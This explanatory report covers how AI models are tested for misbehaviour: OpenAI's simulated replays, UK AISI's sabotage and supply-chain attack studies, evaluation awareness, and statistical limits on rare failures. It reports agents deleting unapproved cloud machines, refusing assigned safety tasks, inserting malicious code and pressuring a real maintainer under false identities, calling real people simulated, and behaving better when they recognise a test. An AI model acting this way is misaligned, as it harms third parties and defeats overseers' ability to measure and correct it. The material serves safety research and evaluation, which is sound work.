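A chat can be replayed from its text alone, but replaying an agent's session also requires the files, programs and websites it used, which have since changed. If OpenAI let an unreleased model act on live systems, the model could do real harm during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

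To make the simulator's responses realistic, OpenAI gave it the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI then showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had all of these aids, the judge wrongly picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

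When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. In July, OpenAI reported a win rate of 42% for simulated sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the judge. The drop may mean that the simulation was less realistic or that a stronger judge was better at recognising simulations.

The GPT-5.6 simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it ran the clean-up on three others, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that such behaviour was still rare,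 and advised users to supervise the model on long coding tasks.

The digital bank Nubank uses simulation more cautiously. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how its engineers test customer-service agents in simulated conversations with imitation tools before customers use them. The tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. They cannot show what happens in the systems behind the tools, so Nubank uses them to screen agents and bases release decisions on results with real customers.

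### Failures that a replay misses

In OpenAI's experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen about five times a day in a service that handles a million replies a day. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could use methods for estimating rare events.

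An audit can rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at still higher rates. For GPT-5.4, the team registered the hypothesis that no new kind would occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain 20 examples on average, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten would be 0.5%. Even with ten such kinds, the chance that at least one appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%. The audit after release found no new kinds.

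That conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with at least ten examples. The evidence for this is a single success, when a retrospective audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. The behaviour was fairly common in that model, so the audit might have missed a rarer or subtler one.

Old conversations also cannot test abilities that the old model lacked. If a new model is the first that can make purchases, few people will have asked its predecessor to make them. The study covered successive versions of one series, and Williams and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Each replay also simulates only one reply. In early experiments, the team saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several, but the replays could still miss a failure that builds up over a long exchange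 with the new model.

Grader errors are harder to detect from the results, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the measured rate used to check it. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies, both figures will be half the true rate and the forecast will look accurate. The comparison tests only whether OpenAI can predict how often its grader will flag replies, so the grader's accuracy has to be checked separately.

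OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports detection rates for the monitor that grades coding agents. On 21 real transcripts that people had judged severe, classified ten times each, the monitor gave a severe rating 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed each category's description from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unknown kind of misbehaviour. The monitor still detected 95% of the severe cases but rated fewer than half of them as severe. Human reviewers mainly read the cases rated severe.

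Many of the graders also depend on the chain of thought to reveal a model's intentions. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* relays that Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, drew about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Gonzales (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI acknowledges Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Fewer flags could mean that the model behaves better, or that its reasoning reveals less. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

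### Who can check the forecasts

A published forecast is useful as evidence only if someone later compares it with the real rate. OpenAI could not make a fair comparison for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. In April it estimated that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would violate its harassment policy, and in July it forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the method. OpenAI has said that it will prioritize making such comparisons possible for future models.

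The company deserves some credit for publishing its worst miss and a failed hypothesis. Still, no outside group appears to have replicated the study, and none could replicate it exactly without the private conversations. Outside commentators have mostly accepted the results without question. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* repeated the findings about GPT-5.6 Sol, and the blogger thezvi welcomed the move from difficult prompts to real traffic in *GPT-5.6*.

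WildChat, a public collection of conversations, can partly substitute for recent private data. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

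A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger, at a factor of about 37, for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat because its conversations are old. Outsiders can therefore use WildChat to roughly check ordinary chat failures, but not the behaviour of agents.

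Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, a testing tool developed by Anthropic, the two rankings almost matched. They caution that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models by "marking its own homework". Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but both judges could share the same preference.

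## How test conditions changed agents' behaviour in UK AISI's studies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, got very different results depending on the agents' instructions, their scenarios and how real their surroundings seemed. It ran several studies in 2026 with Petri, the tool behind one of the rankings that Sheahan and Carroll compared, and also ran one test on the live internet. In Petri, a second model makes up the scene, writes the user's messages to the model being tested and invents the output of every tool, so testers can study situations that are rare or dangerous in real use.

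### No sabotage in the April study

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether an agent working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. In each scenario, the agent had to change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model, either itself or another one, for example by writing training data to make the model less inclined to preserve itself.

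The researchers found no sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but people read some of them and found that those were all false alarms. Usually the agent had done imperfect work with a reasonable motive.

The text of the case study does not give the number of runs, which is needed to calculate an upper confidence bound. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also often refused the safety tasks, objecting, for instance, that models should be free to report wrongdoing. A refusal is little evidence of whether the agent would have sabotaged work it had accepted, so a run that ends in one should not count as a full trial. The researchers also had no confirmed cases of sabotage to use in tuning their judge, and they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would notice.

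### Comparing the tests with real coding sessions

Finding no failures is also weaker evidence of safety if the agents recognised that they were being tested. To check how realistic their simulation was, Souly and colleagues used AISI staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had a model summarise each session as a task and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from a test.

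The early Opus 4.5 did best, at 62%, and most of the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. But all of them were better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, often because the stakes were unusually high.

The researchers distinguish between an agent suspecting a test because of the environment, such as a tool that returns implausible output, and suspecting one because of the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind of suspicion. The second may be unavoidable, but it distorts a forecast less if the task would arouse the same suspicion in real use.

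### 122 runs with live internet access

In July, AISI gave agents a difficult hacking exercise that required them to break into a simulated network and find hidden data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI gave them access to the live internet and switched off the cyber classifiers that normally block dangerous activity. It had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time.

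Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the remaining nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's.

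| Model | Runs | Runs affected | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall 8% rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 26 would have been affected at that model's rate.

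These intervals understate the real uncertainty because they assume independent runs, and the July runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how others working on the same challenge could reuse what it had set up, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also used something that another company's agent had left exposed. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

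The rate is most relevant to similar security tests, and perhaps to work inside AI companies where agents pursue hard goals for a long time with open internet access and weakened safeguards. It does not apply to public products, which have their filters switched on, or to ordinary office work. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and that it has no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

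In some runs of the exercise, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted targets. This may have raised the rate at which agents went out of bounds, although some did so even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet or that they should leave outsiders alone.

AISI had chosen to allow internet access. The security company Irregular told models in its own exercise that they had none, but a configuration error connected them. OpenAI recounts that the name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and a model exploited the real website. In August 2026, METR reported on an OpenAI test in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

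### One model, several rates

AISI then studied the behaviour in simulations with no connection to real systems. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) presented the first results in September. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to eight models in November. Both studies used 100 invented hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. The filters were off again. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project.

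| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

For the two models with no attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound is 1.0% after 300 runs and 0.6% after 500. But the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios three or five times. If a scenario always produced the same result, each model would have had only 100 independent trials, and both bounds would be 3%.

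The two models with clean records also differed in their stated reasons for stopping short of an attack. Opus 5.5's reasons were mostly that the attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's attack rate might therefore rise if the obstacles became smaller or the model more capable, although the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

Mythos 5's 60% rate is almost three times its rate in July, even though the July count also included less serious actions. AISI designed the simulated scenarios to draw out this behaviour, whereas the July exercise was a routine test of hacking skill. Neither figure shows how often the model behaves this way in general.

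GPT-6 Astra's results varied just as much. In September, it attempted delivery in 29% of runs across all scenarios. In the ten scenarios where it had done so most often in early tests, it attempted delivery in 26 of 50 runs, or 52%. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions for those ten, the count fell to 4 of 49, or 8%. An operator who writes clearer instructions could therefore see a much lower rate than the one measured in testing, but not necessarily zero.

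The absence of a human operator also affected Astra's behaviour. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, it received an automatic instruction to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The test did not measure how often Astra would have attacked if a person had refused permission.

Some runs also ended too early to show everything an agent might do. Opus 4.8's reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text it could process. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's rate could be higher in longer tests.

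### Two kinds of suspicion with opposite effects

An agent that concludes its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no real victim. Järviniemi and colleagues call this conclusion simulation awareness, and it can make the measured attack rate higher than the rate in real use. If the agent instead recognises that someone is testing its alignment, it may behave well for the test, which would make the measured rate too low.

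To see how these effects combine, suppose an older and a newer model would each attack in 10% of the cases they took to be real.

| How the agent sees its situation | Chance of attack | Share of older model's test runs | Share of newer model's test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Simulated | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment test | 0% | 50% | 80% |

The older model attacks in 0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 14% of its test runs, and the newer one in 0.1 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 5%. The newer model looks almost three times as safe, although both would attack equally often in situations they took to be real.

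AISI found signs of both kinds of suspicion. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for every other model. This may explain part of Astra's high rate. Removing those runs would not solve the problem, because only about 33 of the 300 would remain. Even if none of the 33 contained an attack, the upper bound on the attack rate would still be 8.7%.

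Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but their reasoning mentioned far more often that they might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models are better aligned or better at recognising the test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described the same difficulty after training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert misbehaviour. The models misbehaved covertly far less often after the training, but their reasoning also contained more frequent references to being tested. The researchers found that awareness of being tested reduced covert misbehaviour, so they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

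A model's statement that its target is simulated may also be an excuse for an attack rather than its cause. In July, Mythos 5 called real people "personas" while targeting them. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed that run in a simulator from just before the agent submitted its code, and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work. In one version, 16 edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually said, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

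The model's arguments were also often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All of the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training had rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task.

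If they are right, a tester should not dismiss an attack just because the agent called its target fake, since an agent can form the same belief during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI, which found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

### When a model says nothing about a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's reasoning and replies for mentions of a test. In the April study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Yet when asked to tell tests from real sessions, it did at least as well as Sonnet 4.5, and slightly better in some comparisons.

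GPT-5 never mentioned a test in that study, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning. Even when researchers can read all of a model's reasoning, they may miss the relevant passages. Astra's reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models that AISI's tools sometimes failed to detect its statements that the environment was simulated.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. In the November study, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards about the task's purpose, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the thought, so the 45% figure doesn't measure how often the model recognised a test during the task. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats spoken awareness as a lower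 bound and recognition when asked as probably closer to an upper bound.

GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned being tested in UK AISI's experiments, though researchers could not always see its reasoning. But when a copy of the model compared an ordinary Petri transcript with a real conversation, it ranked the real one as more realistic 99% of the time. The real conversations were ordinary chats, so the copy could have recognised the tests by their unusual subjects.

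### Making tests harder to recognise

OpenAI's replays of real conversations are hard to recognise as tests, but they can't include situations that users have not yet created. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore try to make invented scenarios more realistic.

In the first method, the model that runs the scene drafts several versions of its next message or tool result, then revises them after a copy of the model under test criticises them. The copy then chooses the version that looks most like real use. The second method, for coding tests, runs the agent inside software that developers use, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation.

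To measure realism, the researchers again showed a copy of the tested model one test transcript and one real transcript, and asked which was more realistic. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, it should choose the test transcript half the time. The table gives the results for the first method.

| Model | Ordinary test chosen | Refined test chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
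| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The second method raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21% in coding tests, but left the other four models at 3% or less. Combining the methods gave the best result for every model in those tests.

In more realistic tests, an automated score for worrying behaviour was higher for three of the four models in the table and lower for GPT-5.5. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps, such as e-mailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody else to turn to. The realistic versions did not create that situation. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often when they arrived gradually as part of routine work. The realistic tests therefore changed what the agents had to respond to, as well as how easily they could recognise a test.

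Refinement can also move a scene away from the behaviour testers want to study. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the test followed its original plan fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. The method also lets a copy of the tested model influence the test. A model could in principle exploit this, although the researchers saw no sign of it.

The hardest comparison used the opening requests from 50 real Claude Code sessions, so that the models judging the transcripts could not identify the test from its task. Copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still ranked the real session as more realistic over 80% of the time, even with whichever method worked best.

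## Finding the conditions a test has left out

AISI found how much GPT-6 Astra's behaviour depended on its instructions because its researchers thought of changing them. Testers also need ways to find conditions that nobody has thought of. This is especially hard in machine learning, because one training procedure can produce several models that pass the same test but fail in different ways under other conditions.

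### Fifty copies of one image classifier

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google showed how common this is in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new examples like those they were trained on but behave differently on other kinds. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs, digitally altered versions of them, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

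| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was at most weakly related to accuracy on the altered ones, so a developer could not have found the most robust copy by picking the one with the best test score.

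The medical example was a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies that differed only in the random start of their final training stage. They trained the copies on images from four types of camera and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were almost equally trustworthy for the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in trustworthiness for the fifth.

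A different problem arises when the training data favor the wrong rule. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots, and every copy trained on such pictures would probably learn the same shortcut. When a training procedure is underspecified, by contrast, the data do not determine which rule a model learns, so a defect can appear in one copy and not in the next. A developer therefore cannot assume that one model's failure record applies to a retrained model, even with the same code and data.

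### Language models that score alike

The same pattern appears in recent experiments on language models, with some reassuring exceptions. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 training runs, using ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can therefore have the same failure rate but fail on different questions.

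The differences seem larger for rare inputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models with different seeds come to agree more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones. Safety scores also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, a small Llama model further trained on the same data scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models trained on the same data from different seeds fail to refuse noticeably different prompts, even after the same safety training.

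Models with matching test scores can also differ in ways that appear only when a developer trains them further. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of one partly trained model, each on a different final 500 million tokens of text, about 1% of its training up to then. After the same instruction training, the versions scored within about one percentage point of one another on refusals, general ability and following instructions. A further round of training, again the same for every version, then cut the refusal rate by 32 points in the version that had ended on ordinary web text and by 24 points in the one that had ended on safety material.

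Most of these models had a billion parameters or fewer, and training dozens of copies of a leading commercial model would be extremely expensive. Some of the variation may shrink as models get larger. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models came back into agreement faster late in training. But when D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image test with a larger classifier trained on far more data, its copies still varied much more on some altered photographs than on ordinary ones.

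### When accuracy carries over

Another well-known result seems to contradict underspecification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line, so the first accuracy predicted the second.

The line is clearest when both accuracies are converted to positions on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would score 1.64 × 0.7 = 1.15 on the shifted data, or 87.5% accuracy. A model with 99% accuracy on familiar data would reach 94.8%. The table shows R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

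| Change from familiar to shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, newly collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet, newly collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, later years and the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera sites, pretrained models | 0.88 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera sites, models trained from scratch | 0.54 | 63 |
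| Small photographs with random noise added | 0.44 | not given |

Miller and colleagues found one of the exceptions in models that looked for tumours in tissue images. The models' accuracy at familiar hospitals had no precise linear relationship to their accuracy at a new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one.

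The two findings are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, and a strong model usually does better in both settings. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 were equally strong on familiar data, so a line would predict almost the same accuracy on shifted data for all of them and could not explain why they differed. Drawing a line also requires labelled data from the new setting. A hospital that has tested 20 earlier models on its own patients can use a line to predict how the next model will do there, but nobody can draw one for a condition that no one has thought to test.

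An average over the new images can also hide a group, say 10% of them, for which the line slopes in the opposite direction.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 80% | 90% |
| New images, ordinary (90%) | 70% | 82% |
| New images, special group (10%) | 60% | 40% |
| All new images | 69% | 78% |

The stronger model looks better overall in the new setting, although it fails much more often on the special group. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups in standard benchmarks where higher accuracy on familiar data does not bring higher accuracy on new data. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for new examples that the models with the best accuracy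 on familiar data tended to get wrong, separating out images that were simply hard to classify.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that in many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data because the benchmarks leave out the shifts that would lower the accuracy of models that use shortcuts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse this relationship.

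### Holding out a whole condition

Testers usually check a fit on examples that they set aside at random. Every condition then tends to appear in both the examples used for the fit and those set aside, so the check cannot show what happens when a new condition appears. A stricter check groups the records by a condition such as camera, hospital, city or month. The testers remove one group, fit the failure rate to the others and write down a prediction for the missing group, with an interval. They then compare the prediction with the records they removed, and repeat this for each group. If the prediction for one group is far off, they look for what sets that group apart. Testers who applied this check to the shuttle would have predicted less than one damaged flight among the four coldest launches, all of which had damage.

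Researchers can use the same method to check whether a pattern lasts, by holding out later data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the highest test scores that models could reach with a given amount of computing power. They fitted their curves to earlier generations of models and checked them on later releases. The curves still fit well on four of six tasks, but in mathematics the highest attainable scores kept rising over time. Computing power alone therefore did not explain the mathematics scores, and the missing factor may have been better training methods.

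The number of groups limits what such a check can prove. If a fit correctly predicts the results for each of eight hospitals in turn, that counts as only eight trials, no matter how many patients each hospital treated. The 95% upper bound on the chance that it fails at the next hospital is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. Even this bound assumes that the eight are a random sample of the hospitals where the system will be used.

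It is also hard to tell whether a condition is new to a model trained on much of the internet. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) warn that such training data may already contain the kind of image that is supposed to be unseen. For example, a developer can remove sketches from the test records, but the model may have trained on thousands of them.

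### Changing one factor, then several

A tester who already suspects that a factor matters can measure its effect by changing only that factor in many ordinary test cases and comparing each result with the original. Because the two versions of a case are otherwise identical, unrelated differences between cases don't distort the comparison. D'Amour and colleagues used this method to look for gender stereotypes. They took a sentence such as "a doctor is walking", replaced the doctor with a man or a woman, and measured which version a language model rated as more similar to the original. Models that differed only in their random seed relied on such stereotypes to very different degrees.

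Changing one factor at a time misses failures that need two at once. A car may start with an old battery in summer and with a new battery in frost, but fail with an old battery in frost. Ten factors that are each present or absent have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen combinations are enough to include every setting of any two factors, and 12 are enough for any three.

If an AI system behaves randomly, testers have to run many trials of each combination. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, so testing six combinations takes 1,794 trials, compared with about 306,000 for all 1,024. The smaller plan can miss a failure that occurs only when four factors are present together, and neither plan covers a factor that is not on the list. If the system fails on a combination, testers still have to change the factors one at a time to find out which ones matter.

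### Watching the inputs in use

After release, a developer can check whether real inputs still resemble those in the tests. The developer records measurable features of the test inputs, such as brightness, language or length, or the model's internal activations when it processes them. A monitor measures how far each new input is from the recorded ones and flags those beyond a threshold. The developer sets this threshold based on how many false alarms are acceptable. The system can pass a flagged input to a person, switch to a safer mode or stop.

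This monitoring can fail even in a model that scores well on ordinary tests. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 500 models on five properties, including accuracy on familiar data and the ability to flag inputs from outside the intended domain. The properties were largely independent.

False alarms can also overwhelm the people who check them. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 99% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs, it will flag 99 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 9,999 familiar ones, so only about one flag in 100 is correct. A change in totals is easier to detect than a single unfamiliar input. If rainy nights made up 1% of the tests but 5% of the next 10,000 inputs, the monitor will count about 500 instead of the expected 100, far too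 many to be due to chance.

Disagreement between copies of a model is another possible alarm. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. But they agreed on the other 49% of the ObjectNet images, and each copy was right on only about 26%, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 23%. Disagreement would not have flagged any of those images. Like Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, the copies share too many mistakes for comparing their answers to be a full check.

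An input monitor also misses dangerous conditions that don't affect the features it measures, and failures caused by a software update when the inputs haven't changed. Some methods use unlabelled new inputs to predict a model's accuracy on them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the model has learned a strong shortcut that holds in some groups but not in others. Detection is useful only if the system then responds correctly, and Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the flood but still drove into it.

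### Recording near misses

Failures are often too rare for testers to see a change in their rate, but near misses may be common enough. Before testing starts, testers write down the range they expect for each measurement, such as the distance to the next car or the number of times an agent tries a forbidden command before a filter blocks it. They record every result outside that range, even if the run ended well, and look for a cause. They also need to decide in advance what rate or size of deviation will stop the tests, because people tend to get used to deviations that do no harm, as NASA did with eroded O-rings.

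Suppose an agent had no failures in two consecutive sets of 1,000 test runs, but had 30 commands blocked in the first set and 60 in the second. If the blocked commands are independent, a difference of 30 is more than three times what chance would typically produce, so something has probably changed that the failure record doesn't show.

Unexpected deviations during training can serve the same purpose. Van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 language models. Only two had unusual accuracy for their size, and only those two showed sudden jumps in prediction error during training. A developer who noticed the jumps would have had a reason to test those models more thoroughly.

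Testers cannot work out a failure rate from near misses unless they know how often a near miss turns into a failure, and that share may change with the conditions. For example, a filter might miss one in 1,000 of the commands it should block on an ordinary day, but it could miss a much larger share after the agent learns a new way of writing the command. This method also gives no warning of failures that happen without any earlier sign.

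### Searching for failures on purpose

Random testing mostly covers easy cases. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes a more efficient three-step method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Its example is a car that follows another at various speeds and distances.

1. Find the region where failures are likely. A statistical model estimates where safe conditions end, and the testers choose new simulations near that boundary, where the results are most informative.
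2. Draw most of the tests from that region and the rest from normal operation.
3. Correct for the extra dangerous cases with importance sampling, the method that Angell and colleagues applied to language models, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in normal operation.

The tests from normal operation protect the estimate against a bad guess in the first step. If a share α of the tests comes from the dangerous region, no single result can have a weight above 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.8 the largest possible weight is 5, so one unexpected failure in 500 tests raises the estimate by at most one percentage point, not by ten as in the earlier example with two ways to fail. The mixture does not solve the problem of coverage, because only 100 of the 500 tests would come from normal operation, and they would have about a 0.5% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 20,000 uses.

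In simulations of a car with adaptive cruise control and of a small drone, this method gave tighter upper bounds than random testing. DNV stresses that the bound holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed mix of normal conditions is right. A search also covers only the variables the simulator contains. A search that varies speed and distance on a dry road can find the most dangerous combination of the two without revealing that ice matters.

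### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen

Testers can use the failures they have found to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type. Suppose a test produces 40 failures, which the testers sort into types by cause, and 12 of the types appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of types seen once divided by the total number of failures. In this example, the chance is about 12/40, or 30%.

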